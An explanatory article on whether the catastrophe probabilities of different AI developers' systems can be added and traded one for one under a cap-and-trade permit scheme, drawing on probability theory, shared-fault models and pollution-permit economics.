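# Can catastrophe probabilities from different AI systems be added and traded one for one?

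## What a permit in catastrophe probability is, and what trading it assumes

An AI catastrophe is a disaster caused by an artificial intelligence system that kills a great many people or permanently ends human control over the future. A handful of companies are developing systems that might cause one. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out that discussions of AI risk management tend to look at one company at a time, although "society is accepting risk from all companies collectively". To limit this collective risk, a regulator could cap the probability of a catastrophe from all systems together, issue permits for shares of it, and let developers buy and sell them, as in the markets governments already run for air pollution. Whether this would work depends largely on whether a percentage point of risk from one system can replace a percentage point from another.

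### How cap-and-trade works

Cap-and-trade starts with a limit on the combined emissions of a group of polluters. The regulator divides the limit into allowances, gives them away or auctions them, and requires every polluter to hold enough at the end of each period to cover its emissions. In the US Acid Rain Program, one allowance covers one ton of sulphur dioxide, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *How Do Emissions Trading Programs Work?* A power plant that emits less than its allowances cover can sell the surplus or save it. A plant that falls short must make up the shortfall from the next period's allowances and pay a penalty for every missing ton.

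Trading lets the group meet the limit for less money than if every plant had to make the same cut, because plants that can cut emissions cheaply cut more than they have to and sell their spare permits to plants that cannot. The regulator does not need to know in advance which plants can cut cheaply. The European Union opened the largest carbon market of this kind in 2005, and Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* puts the fall in the emissions it covers at roughly 47 percent.

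EPA's *What Is Emissions Trading?* says such markets work best when there are many sources, the harm spreads over a large area, and regulators can measure emissions consistently and accurately. AI catastrophe meets the condition about area, since the harm could reach the whole world. It fits the condition about many sources poorly, because the blog post *marginal risk is bs* counts between three and ten frontier developers (companies building the most capable systems), and it fits the condition about measurement worst.

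Instruments in smokestacks measure sulphur dioxide emissions, but assessors have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe beforehand. Later events barely test their estimates, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the true probability was 0.1 percent or 1 percent. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that past incidents provide little data, so the estimates have to rest on modelling and expert judgement. They add that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

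Tons also add up without any further assumption, so two plants that emit a ton each have emitted two tons, however the plants are connected. The way probabilities combine depends on how the events are related, and most of the argument over trading is about this difficulty.

A catastrophe probability must also specify the period it covers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how to convert a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet, into a probability over a longer period. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is below 12 percent because the hazard in later months applies only if no catastrophe has already happened.

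### One trade

A system's standalone probability is the probability that it causes a catastrophe in the stated period, whatever the other systems do. The certified estimate is the figure an assessor assigns to this probability. Each permit lets a developer impose one hundredth of a percentage point of catastrophe probability, and the cap is the number of permits the regulator issues.

The standalone definition excludes from a company's estimate any risk that its competitors' systems add. Koessler and colleagues leave open whether the estimate should include that risk, but they warn that if it did, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

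Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits to three developers, each permit covering 0.01 percentage points of catastrophe probability. The assessor certifies A's system at 0.5 percent, B's at 0.2 percent and C's at 0.3 percent. A then improves its safeguards, and the assessor lowers its estimate to 0.4 percent. A sells the ten permits it no longer needs to B, which uses them to release a more capable system certified at 0.3 percent. The certified estimates add up to 1.0 percent, as they did at the start. If A spent 20 million dollars on the improvement, and B would have had to spend 50 million to remove as much risk from its new system, any price between those figures for the ten permits leaves both better off.

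This is one-for-one trading because the ten permits cover 0.1 percentage points whether A or B holds them. Regulators already accept similar offsets within a single activity. Koessler and colleagues report that US rocket launches used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three replaced them, so a launch can now have more risk from debris if it has less from the other two. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed framework for monitoring AI risk continuously, would let an excess in one component of an AI system (its data, hardware or models) use budget left over from another. It also requires the budget to cover any error from splitting the system's risk into parts. A permit market would extend these offsets from the parts of one system to the systems of rival companies.

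### Whether the probabilities add up

The trade raises two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the standalone probabilities add up to the total probability, meaning the probability that at least one catastrophe happens, from any system or combination of systems. The second is whether the trade leaves that total unchanged. An example with dice is enough to answer the first question.

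Suppose A and B each lose if a die shows a particular number, so each has a standalone probability of losing of 1 in 6. If they throw separate dice, the results are independent. A's result doesn't affect B's chance of losing, and the chance that both lose is the product, 1 in 36. If they share one die and both lose on a six, each still loses one time in six, but they always lose together. The shared die is a shared cause, a single event that can make several systems fail. For AI, a shared cause might be a flawed training method that several developers use.

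Correlation is broader than shared cause. Two failures are positively correlated if they happen together more often than they would if independent, and negatively correlated if they do so less often. A shared cause can produce positive correlation, but so can A's failure setting off B's. If a single die is rolled for both, and A fails on a six while B fails on a one, their failures are negatively correlated because they can never happen together. Cases can also be mixed. For example, a coin toss could decide whether A and B share a die or each roll their own.

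| Arrangement | At least one loses | Both lose | Average number of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dice | 30.6% | 2.8% | 0.33 |
| One die, both lose on a six | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.33 |
| One die, A loses on a six, B on a one | 33.3% | 0% | 0.33 |
| A coin decides between separate dice and one die on which both lose on a six | 23.6% | 9.7% | 0.33 |

The standalone probabilities are the same in every row and sum to 33.3 percent, but the total chance of at least one loss ranges from half that sum to all of it. So even accurate certified estimates do not determine the total. The difference between the sum and the total matters much less when the risks are small and independent. If the systems of A, B and C in the example fail independently, the total before the trade is 0.997 percent, compared with a sum of 1.0 percent.

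The dice comparison omits harm that AI systems cause in combination. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), observes that two models with slightly different abilities can do more harm together than either could alone. The risk of such harm is part of the total probability but not of either system's own, so the total can exceed the sum of the standalone probabilities.

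### Whether a trade changes the total

A trade between two systems can leave the total probability of catastrophe unchanged even when adding their standalone probabilities gives the wrong total. The trade only requires that a small decrease in A's standalone probability lowers the total by as much as an equal increase in B's raises it. For example, if each unit of risk from either system added only half a unit to the total, the sum would be far too high, but the trade would still leave the total unchanged.

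Suppose that, for the same three developers, 0.1 percentage points of A's risk and 0.1 of B's come from one shared fault, which makes both systems fail whenever it occurs. The rest of each developer's risk comes from faults found only in its own system. Suppose also, for simplicity, that no two separate faults occur in the same period. Adding the three risks gives 1.0 percent, but this counts the shared fault twice, so the total probability is 0.9 percent.

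A can earn its ten permits by repairing some of its own faults or by protecting its system against the shared fault. In both cases, B uses the permits for new faults of its own.

| | A | B | C | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| After, if A repaired its own faults | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| After, if A escaped the shared fault | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

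If A repaired its own faults, the trade left the total unchanged, although the sum overstates it both before and after. If A escaped the shared fault, the total rose by the full 0.1 points, because that fault still brings down B's system as often as before and B has added new risk. The sum now happens to equal the total. The regulator's records are identical in the two cases, and the total stays within the cap in both, but only the first trade was neutral. To judge whether a trade is neutral, the regulator therefore has to know which failures A removed and whether another system would have failed at the same moment anyway, as well as the size of A's cut.

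### What the cap might limit

So far the cap has stood for a limit on the probability of at least one catastrophe. A regulator could choose something else.

It could limit expected harm, which is the sum over all possible outcomes of each outcome's probability times its harm. Two systems with the same standalone probability of catastrophe can differ widely on this measure. A 0.1 percent chance of ten million deaths is 10,000 expected deaths, while a 0.1 percent chance of 100,000 deaths is 100. A permit in probability alone treats the two as equal. Expected harm can be added across systems whatever the correlation, as long as a second disaster does as much damage as it would have done alone. This is why the average number of losses is the same for every arrangement of the dice. But after extinction or a permanent loss of control, a second catastrophe adds no further harm, so expected harm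 becomes the probability of at least one catastrophe times its severity.

The regulator could instead limit the chance of several failures at once, reasoning that a society might recover from one disaster but not from three together. This choice affects which systems count as dangerous. When A and B share a die and both lose on a six, they have the lowest chance in the table of at least one loss and the highest chance of two. A shared cause therefore makes it easier to meet a cap on the chance of at least one loss but harder to meet a cap on the chance of two, even though A's and B's standalone probabilities stay the same. From here on, the cap applies to the probability of at least one catastrophe unless otherwise stated.

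### What exists, and the four positions

No market in catastrophe probability exists, but the idea dates back to at least 2016, when the forum post *Risk Contracts* proposed tradable budgets for the chance of destroying the world. The closest current proposal is *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Outside assessors with an employee's level of access would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates, for example at 1 percent existential risk per company per month. That average would serve as a certified estimate, and the example cap equals 100 permits a month for each company. To reach this cap, the group accepts a 40 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover over the whole period of rapid development and divides it among three companies, which makes sense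 only if the companies' risks can be added. The proposal includes no trading, and the group concedes that the assessments would be subjective and that companies would pressure the assessors to give low estimates.

There is currently little to trade. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no AI provider that stated the risk it would tolerate as severity times probability. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties.

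Several proposals would trade something easier to count than catastrophe probability. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a market that rewards the efficient use of computing power. Under "Plan A", a scenario that *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes, governments would auction tradable permits to build computing hardware and robots. Christoph's permits would also cover computing power, weighted by risk, though he cautions that "compute is not harm". Catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* discusses, pass the financial losses from a disaster to investors but do not limit anyone's right to impose the risk.

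There are four positions on one-for-one trading. The simplest is that the probabilities are small enough to be added approximately, so permits should trade equally. The second is that permits should trade only at exchange rates, which fix how much standalone probability one system may add when another gives up one unit. The third is that no fixed rate can be right, because the danger from one system depends on what the other systems and their developers are doing. The fourth is that every system should have a limit and developers should be forbidden from buying permits to exceed it. This is close to the view in *marginal risk is bs* that developers should coordinate to build no AI that poses an unacceptable risk.

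## The case for adding the probabilities and trading them one for one

The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. The case for trading permits one for one starts from this theorem, called the union bound or Boole's inequality. It holds whether the events are independent, share a cause or can never happen together, so a regulator can use it without knowing how the failures of different AI systems are related.

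### Why the sum is a ceiling

Suppose there are n systems, with standalone probabilities x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let N be the number of them that cause a catastrophe in the coming year. Each system i adds one to N with probability xᵢ, so it contributes xᵢ to the average of N, weighted by probability. That average is therefore x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.

Each entry scores 1 if at least one system causes a catastrophe and 0 if none does. The average score is the total probability. The score is never higher than N, so the total is never higher than the sum.

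The sum of the systems' probabilities exceeds the total risk, meaning the probability of at least one catastrophe, by the expected number of catastrophes beyond the first. That excess is zero if no two systems can both cause a catastrophe. The total risk is at least as high as the largest single risk, so with n systems the sum is at most n times the total risk. With ten frontier developers and one system each, adding would overstate the total risk by at most a factor of ten.

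If the regulator issues 100 permits of 0.01 percentage points, the certified estimates sum to at most 1 percent, and so the total is at most 1 percent. A one-for-one trade changes who holds the permits but not how many there are, so the limit holds after any number of trades. A trade can still raise the total within the limit, as when A escaped the shared fault. A supporter of one-for-one trading can accept this, because the regulator promised the public a maximum and has kept to it.

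Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future, expects most pairs of existential risks to be positively correlated. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, he suggests checking how much correlation matters by assuming in turn that the risks are independent, fully correlated, and fully anti-correlated. Ten systems at 0.1 percent each stay within a cap of 1 percent in all three cases, with a total risk of 0.996 percent if they are independent, 0.1 percent if they always fail together, and 1.0 percent if no two can fail in the same period.

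### What the guarantee depends on

The estimates have to be right, or at least not too low. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when an expert calculates a small probability, the result is conditional on the theory, the model and the arithmetic being sound. Suppose an assessor certifies a system at 0.01 percent, but there is a 1 percent chance that the safety argument is flawed and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then about 0.11 percent, and the developer should hold eleven permits instead of one.

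The estimates don't have to be exact, however. In the comments on *Risk Contracts*, the proposer tells a critic that a risk budget needs only upper bounds, which engineers can sometimes establish by adding safeguards of known reliability. If every certified estimate is at least as high as the true probability, the true total stays within the cap. Another commenter replies by citing Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed even though the risk calculated from its models was low, and argues that people who trust such a model often take more of the risks it leaves out. This is a serious objection to any cap on estimated risk, including one without trading.

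Upper bounds create a problem specific to trading. Suppose an assessor lowers A's estimate because new tests have reduced the uncertainty, although A's system is no safer than before. A can then sell the freed permits to B, who can use them to add real risk. If both estimates are still upper bounds, the total actual risk stays within the cap, but the trade has increased it.

The guarantee also requires that every catastrophe come from a certified system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish several pathways to disaster, including misaligned autonomous systems, human misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment. They note that the pathways overlap, and that combining them into one figure would require compatible definitions and an explicit treatment of dependence. To set a ceiling on the total probability, the regulator still needs compatible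 definitions but can ignore overlap, which only brings the total further below the sum of the separate probabilities.

Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a catastrophe that might not be attributable to any single system, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they permanently lose meaningful influence. Each system on its own might have a near-zero probability of causing this. To cover such cases, the regulator could treat harm from combinations of systems, and from uncertified systems, as one more event and reserve part of the cap for it. If assessors put its probability at 0.2 percent, the regulator would issue 80 permits instead of 100. The union bound would then still apply, provided that trading does not push the joint risk above the reserve and that the estimates do not change with what rivals do.

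### Expected harm adds when harms add

If a regulator capped expected harm instead of probability, the figures for different systems could add exactly, whereas the union bound gives only an upper limit on the combined probability. Let hᵢ be the harm that system i would do on its own and H the harm from all the systems together. If H equals the sum of the hᵢ in every possible outcome, then the expected value of H is the sum of their expected values, because averages always add, even when the harms are correlated. If harms can overlap but never make each other worse, H can be lower than the sum but never higher. Any possible outcome in which it is lower reduces the average, so expected harms then add only if the harms themselves add in every possible outcome.

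Rougier (2016), in *Notes on Risk Assessment, I*, advises risk managers to measure loss in a quantity they can add across places and events, such as money. Rougier also points out that losses do not always add. For example, a second earthquake cannot destroy a building that the first one destroyed unless someone has rebuilt it.

Suppose two independent systems each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. If each disaster would kill a different million people, the expected number of deaths is exactly 20,000. If each would kill all 8 billion people alive, adding the probabilities gives 160 million expected deaths. The true figure is 159.2 million, because addition counts everyone twice if both disasters happen. The probability of at least one disaster is 1.99 percent in both cases.

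Expected harm can stay the same while the probability of a disaster changes a great deal. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) considers a planner who divides a fixed budget of protection among buildings. With three buildings, the planner could make two completely safe and leave the third certain to collapse, or give each a two-thirds chance of survival. Either way, the expected number of collapses is one. But at least one collapse is certain under the first plan, while the chance of at least one under the second is 70.4 percent if the buildings fail independently, and lower if one earthquake tends to destroy all of them or none. A planner who wanted to minimise the chance of any collapse could not treat the two plans as equal, although they use the same budget.

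A cap on expected harm shows how large a permit is, although it does not avoid the problem of adding probabilities for catastrophes that can happen only once. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent considers an estimated upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. For 6 billion people, that limit means 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts that politicians would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. If the catastrophe is human extinction, one permit of 0.01 percentage points allows 800,000 expected deaths among today's population.

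### Independent systems

The union bound leaves open how closely the sum approximates the total. For independent systems the answer is simple, because the probability that none fails is the product of the probabilities that each one does not. The total is therefore 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ). For ten systems with equal risks, this gives:

| Risk of each system | Sum | Total | How far the sum exceeds the total |
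|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09996% | by 0.05% of the total |
| 1% | 10% | 9.56% | by 4.6% of the total |
| 10% | 100% | 65.1% | by 54% of the total |

For independent systems, the sum of the probabilities exceeds the probability of at least one catastrophe by at most half the square of the sum. Under a cap of 1 percent, the gap is at most 0.005 percentage points, or half of one permit, which is too small for any assessor to detect when estimating the risk of an AI system.

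The exchange rate between two independent systems needs its own calculation. Suppose system i gives up a small amount of risk. This lowers the total only in outcomes where no other system fails, so the total falls by that amount times the product of (1 − x) for all the other systems. If system j adds risk, the total rises by the added amount times the product for every system except j. The two products have the same factors except that i's contains (1 − xⱼ) and j's contains (1 − xᵢ). For the total to stay the same, j may therefore add

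(1 − xⱼ) / (1 − xᵢ)

for each unit that i gives up.

If i is at 10 percent and j at 1 percent, the rate is 0.99/0.90, or 1.10. The safer system could add 1.10 units for every unit the riskier one gave up, so trading one for one in this direction lowers the total slightly. Trading one for one in the other direction raises the total, because the riskier system should receive only 0.91 units for each unit the safer one gives up. For A at 0.5 percent and B at 0.2 percent, the rate is 1.003, so B could receive 10.03 permits for ten of A's.

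The philosopher Adam Elga made the same calculation in an online discussion of how to divide money among existential risks. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90 and 99 percent, reducing the larger risk by a small amount raises the overall chance of survival by 10 percent more than reducing the smaller risk by the same amount. If the chances are 80 and 99 percent, the advantage is about 24 percent. Elga calls the difference modest for risks with a survival probability above 90 percent.

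Large independent risks can't be added or traded one for one. If humanity faces independent risks of 90 percent and 10 percent, the total risk is 91 percent. Removing the smaller risk lowers the total to 90 percent, while removing the larger lowers it to 10 percent. The larger risk is nine times the size of the smaller, but removing it does 81 times as much good. Ord discusses how large risks combine in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, and Elga cites him for the point that such effects make very little difference when all the risks are close to zero.

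Whether AI risk is small enough for addition to be accurate depends on whose estimate one uses and over what period. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10 over a hundred years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reports that he thinks his estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. If independent systems had risks that summed to 10 percent, adding them would overstate the combined risk by at most half a percentage point, which is small compared with Ord's range of about 3 to 30 percent. The error is larger for the 40 percent chance of takeover that the AI Futures Project is prepared to accept. If three independent companies had equal risks that summed to 40 percent, the combined risk would be 34.9 percent.

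A regulator that wanted to remove this error as well could count permits in units of −ln(1 − x), where x is a system's probability of causing a catastrophe. This quantity is nearly equal to x when x is small, and it adds exactly across independent systems. A risk of 1 percent becomes 0.01005 and a risk of 10 percent becomes 0.10536. Trading one for one in this unit gives the exchange rate derived above. A supporter of equal trading can therefore fully answer the arithmetical objection for independent systems by using this slightly less familiar unit. The main dispute is about systems that are not independent.

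### Risk contracts and Russian roulette

*Risk Contracts* adds very small probabilities. In its example, a person starts with a budget of 5 in a trillion for the risk of destroying the world, subtracts the risk of each action, and may transfer what is left to others. The rule is to subtract simply "unless correlation between actions is very high". The budget is safe even without this exception because, by the union bound, subtracting overlapping risks in full can only overstate the total risk.

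The size of the budgets matters more. If each of the roughly 7.4 billion people alive in 2016 had a budget of 5 in a trillion, the budgets would sum to 3.7 percent. In the comments, the proposer suggests 1 in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per person instead, which would sum to 7.4 in a million.

Transfers under the proposal are not quite one-for-one. Anyone who passes on part of a budget must first subtract the probability that the recipient will break the contract. The proposal treats a breach as if it had destroyed the world. If A thought there was a 0.02 percent chance that B would break the rules, A would have to give up two extra permits to sell to B. This deduction makes sellers account for weak enforcement, which a plain permit market leaves to inspectors and fines.

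The proposal also covers AI systems that build their own successors. Suppose each system passes on half of its budget and keeps the other half for the risk of getting its successor wrong. The systems then keep a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the original budget, and these amounts never sum to more than the whole, however long the chain. If halving a risk takes one unit of safety work, the first system needs one unit, the second needs two and the tenth needs ten. Ten generations need 55 units in total, and the total grows roughly with the square of the number of generations.

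The main objection in the comments uses Russian roulette. A player who spins the cylinder of a six-chambered revolver before each pull has a 1 in 6 chance of dying each time. Simple subtraction takes a sixth of the budget for each pull, so seven pulls use 7/6 of it. But the chance of dying in seven pulls is 1 − (5/6)⁷, or about 72 percent. Subtraction treats each later pull as if the player were certain to be alive to make it. The amount subtracted also depends on how the game is described, since seven separate pulls use 7/6 of the budget while a single event made up of seven pulls uses about 72 percent.

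The proposer replies that the effect is negligible for small probabilities. If each pull carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the probabilities for seven pulls add up to 0.07 percent, while the actual chance of death is 0.06998 percent. The logarithmic unit removes the discrepancy even for a real revolver. Each pull counts as 0.182, and seven pulls total 1.276 whether they are treated as seven events or one.

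The critic also objects that a budget should be replenished after survival. Someone who has come home safely from a dangerous trip has a whole future to risk again, yet the budget remains depleted. Permits that cover a stated period solve this problem, because the regulator issues new ones for the next period. The risk still accumulates, however. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent in each year that begins without one, the chance over ten years is 9.56 percent, the same as for ten independent systems in one year, each with a 1 percent chance. A regulator therefore has to consider the number of years when setting the annual cap.

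### The practical advantages of one unit

Engineers have used the union bound to trade risk between machines, at least in simulation. Ono and Williams (2009), in *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, describe two unmanned aircraft, a water tanker and a reconnaissance vehicle, fighting a forest fire. The mission fails if either is lost, and the operator wants to keep the chance of failure below, say, 0.1 percent. Both aircraft work better when they fly low, which is more dangerous, but the tanker gains more from flying low. The best plan therefore gives the tanker most of the permitted risk.

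To find this plan, Ono and Williams set up a market among the software agents that control the machines. The program announces a price for risk, and each agent calculates how much to buy to minimise its operating cost plus the cost of the risk. The program raises the price if total demand is above the limit and lowers it if demand is below. When demand equals the limit, every agent faces the same price, and no reallocation can lower the group's total cost. In simulations with eight agents, the market took an average of 37.5 seconds to find the allocation, compared with 318.5 seconds for a central planner.

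It is useful to be able to divide the permitted risk unequally. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, note that earlier methods based on the union bound gave every constraint an equal share, which made their plans more cautious than necessary. More recently, *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) also lets the individual risks vary as long as their sum stays within a set limit.

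These results support the mechanism more than they support using it for AI companies. The software agents calculate their risks from a known model of the machine and its disturbances, and they have no incentive to misreport them. Ono and Williams also assume that no constraint links one agent to another. Their market shows that a single price is enough to divide a fixed amount of risk efficiently, provided someone can measure the risk.

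People who discuss existential risk already use a common unit, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. One permit is 100 microdooms. Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, have used microdooms to estimate how much a career in AI safety achieves. A common unit lets people compare two projects without first agreeing on how valuable the future is. But microdooms measure risk over all time, and people who agree about the risk in one year may disagree about how many dangerous years lie ahead. Permits avoid that disagreement because each one covers a stated period.

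A single unit also keeps the rules simple. If exchange rates differed, a regulator overseeing ten developers would have to set a rate for each of the 45 pairs, or a weight for each developer from which to calculate the rates. It would have to revise these whenever a developer released a new system or changed its training methods. Under one-for-one trading, the regulator only has to check that each developer holds enough permits.

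An exchange rate can block useful trades, which matters more when there are so few frontier developers. In the earlier example, A spent 20 million dollars to free ten permits that saved B 50 million, a net saving of 30 million. If an exchange rate let B add only half as much risk as A gave up, and B's saving fell in proportion to 25 million, the net saving would be only 5 million. At a rate below 0.4, the trade would not happen. A low rate is right if B's new risk raises the total by more than A's reduction lowers it. But if the regulator has set the rate too low by mistake, the market loses a useful trade, and in a market of three companies there may not be another buyer.

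Exchange rates would also give the companies something new to lobby over. Raising the rate in the example from 0.5 to 1 would be worth 25 million dollars to A and B together, so both would have reason to pay experts to argue that their systems fail for unrelated reasons. Most of the evidence would be training data, methods and internal tests that only the companies can see. A regulator with poor information might set rates that do more harm than equal trading. Economists have studied this possibility in pollution markets. Under one-for-one trading, companies could still press for low certified estimates, but they would have nothing else to bargain over once the regulator had set the cap and distributed the permits.

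## The case for exchange rates: shared causes and unevenly mixed pollutants

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a plant emits it, because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere. Economists call carbon dioxide a uniformly mixed pollutant. Sulphur dioxide is a non-uniformly mixed pollutant, since its harm depends on where the plant is and how many people live downwind. EPA's *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (2024) explain that a well-chosen cap on a uniformly mixed pollutant produces a permit price equal to the harm from one more ton. A single price per ton cannot match the harm from sulphur dioxide at every plant.

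Writing for the Cato Institute in 2010, the economists Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn estimated that a ton of sulphur dioxide emitted in Hudson County, New Jersey, just upwind of New York City, does as much damage as 50 tons in rural Klamath County, Oregon. For fine particles, they put the ratio between the most and least harmful locations at about 170. US rules at the time let power plants trade sulphur dioxide ton for ton, so a plant in Hudson County could buy one permit from a plant in Klamath County and emit a ton that did 50 times the harm of the ton it replaced.

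### Montgomery's transfer coefficients

Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, showed how a market could allow for such differences. Krupnick, Oates and Van de Verg (1983), in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, restate the model. A region has m sources of pollution and several receptor points, which are places where the regulator limits the concentration of the pollutant. The transfer coefficient dᵢⱼ is the amount that one unit of emissions from source i adds to the concentration at point j. If each source i emits eᵢ, the concentration at point j is

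d₁ⱼe₁ + d₂ⱼe₂ + … + dₘⱼeₘ.

The regulator issues permits for pollution at each receptor point, up to the limit there. Source i needs dᵢⱼeᵢ permits for every point j that its emissions reach. Montgomery proved that competitive trading in these permits meets all the limits at the lowest total cost, however the regulator first distributes the permits. The regulator has to know the transfer coefficients but not what it costs each source to cut its emissions.

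Suppose a ton emitted by plant P adds two units of pollution to the air over a town, and a ton from plant Q adds one. If P emits one ton less, Q can emit two tons more without changing the pollution over the town. These per-ton amounts are the plants' transfer coefficients, and the exchange rate is their ratio.

*Optimal Design of Permit Markets with an Ex Ante Pollution Target* (Rabotyagov, Feng and Kling, 2006) shows why the regulator loses control of total pollution at any other rate. The paper measures pollution in units of one firm's emissions, so each unit a second firm emits adds d units. If the regulator counts each of the second firm's units as t permits instead, actual pollution differs from the number of permits by (d − t) times the second firm's emissions. The regulator cannot correct for this by adjusting the cap, because it does not know in advance how much the second firm will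 emit.

With several towns, the rate for the same trade can differ from town to town. Suppose a ton from P adds one unit of pollution over a second town and a ton from Q adds two. When P gives up a ton, Q could add two tons without worsening the first town's air, but only half a ton without worsening the second town's. Montgomery also studied a simpler system of emission permits in which no trade may raise pollution at any receptor point, so Q could add only half a ton. Krupnick and colleagues prefer to forbid only trades that push some place above its pollution limit, so Q could add two tons if the second town's air were clean enough.

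A cap on the total probability of catastrophe resembles a region with one receptor point, because it limits a single number. A second limit, on the chance of several catastrophes happening at once, would act as a second receptor point, and the two limits could require different exchange rates for the same trade.

### The same rule for catastrophe probability

The ratio of transfer coefficients is a special case of a broader rule. According to *Optimal Trading Ratios for Pollution Permit Markets* (Holland and Yates, 2014), a regulator with full information should let emissions trade at the ratio of their marginal damages. Marginal damage is the extra harm from one more unit of emissions at a given source when emissions from all other sources stay the same. For a uniformly mixed pollutant such as carbon dioxide, marginal damage is the same at every source, so the rule gives one-for-one trading.

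Muller and Mendelsohn calculated marginal damages with a computer model of US air pollution. They ran the model on emissions data from 2002, added one ton of one pollutant at one source, and ran it again. The difference in damage between the two runs was the marginal damage of that ton. They repeated this for six pollutants at about 10,000 sources, which took about 60,000 runs.

For catastrophe, the harm is the total probability, R, and developers trade the standalone probabilities of their systems, x. The counterpart of marginal damage is dR/dxᵢ, the change in R per unit of a small change in xᵢ. If system i gives up one unit, system j may add

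(dR/dxᵢ) / (dR/dxⱼ)

units without changing the total. If a unit from i adds half as much to R as a unit from j, the exchange rate is one half. For independent systems, this formula gives the rate derived earlier, (1 − xⱼ)/(1 − xᵢ), which is so close to one for small risks that the rule itself recommends trading them equally.

However, a regulator can't assign a single value of dR/dx to a system without specifying which failures the developer has removed. As the trade between A and B showed, a developer lowers R by fixing a fault that only its own system has, but not by fixing one that its rivals still have. Krupnick and colleagues mention a milder version of this problem in air pollution. A plant that installs scrubbers may change how its remaining smoke disperses, so a trade can require the regulator to recalculate the coefficients.

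Holland and Yates also show that the ratio of marginal damages is generally not the best exchange rate when companies know their costs and the regulator doesn't. A fixed cap is too tight if cutting emissions is more expensive than expected, and too loose if it is cheaper. The regulator can reduce this error by giving favourable rates to sources whose emissions tend to rise with the permit price. Total emissions then rise when cuts are expensive and fall when they are cheap. This can justify unequal rates even for carbon dioxide.

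Rabotyagov and colleagues find something similar for a regulator that has to meet its limit only on average. But they find that the ratio of coefficients is still the right rate if the limit must hold whatever the costs turn out to be. A regulator that has promised the public a maximum probability of catastrophe has to meet that stricter condition.

### Ten systems and one shared fault

Suppose ten developers each have one system with a standalone probability of about 1 percent. A standard way to model shared failures is the beta-factor model, which lecture notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, set out. It splits each component's failure rate into an independent part and a part that comes from a shared cause. Here, let s be the probability of a fault that makes all ten systems cause a catastrophe, and u the probability that a given system does so through a fault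 of its own. If all these faults occur independently, there is no catastrophe only when the shared fault and the ten separate faults are all absent. The total probability is therefore

R = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − u)¹⁰.

If half of each system's risk is shared, s and u are both 0.5 percent. Each system's standalone probability is then 0.9975 percent, which an assessor would round to 1 percent, and R is 5.36 percent.

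| Part of each system's risk that comes from the shared fault | At least one catastrophe | At least two | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.56% | 0.43% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Half | 5.36% | 0.61% | 0.5% |
| All | 1% | 1% | 1% |

As with the dice, sharing a fault makes the catastrophes more likely to happen together without changing their average number, here about 0.1. A cap on the probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore easier to meet when the fault is shared.

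This goes against what engineers and bank regulators usually worry about. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of course slides on reliability, also considers ten components that each fail with a probability of 1 percent, then adds a shared cause with a hundredth of that probability. The chance that all ten fail rises from 1 in 10²⁰ to 1 in 10,000, while the chance that at least one fails stays at about 9.6 percent. For a data centre with backup equipment, the danger is that everything fails at once, so even an unlikely shared cause can remove most of the protection that backups provide.

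Banks have a similar problem. In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) modelled banks that spread their money over several kinds of assets. Diversifying makes each bank less likely to fail, but if many banks diversify in the same way, several can become more likely to fail at once. Economic disruption tends to grow faster than the number of failed banks, so they suggest that regulators should encourage banks to diversify differently from one another.

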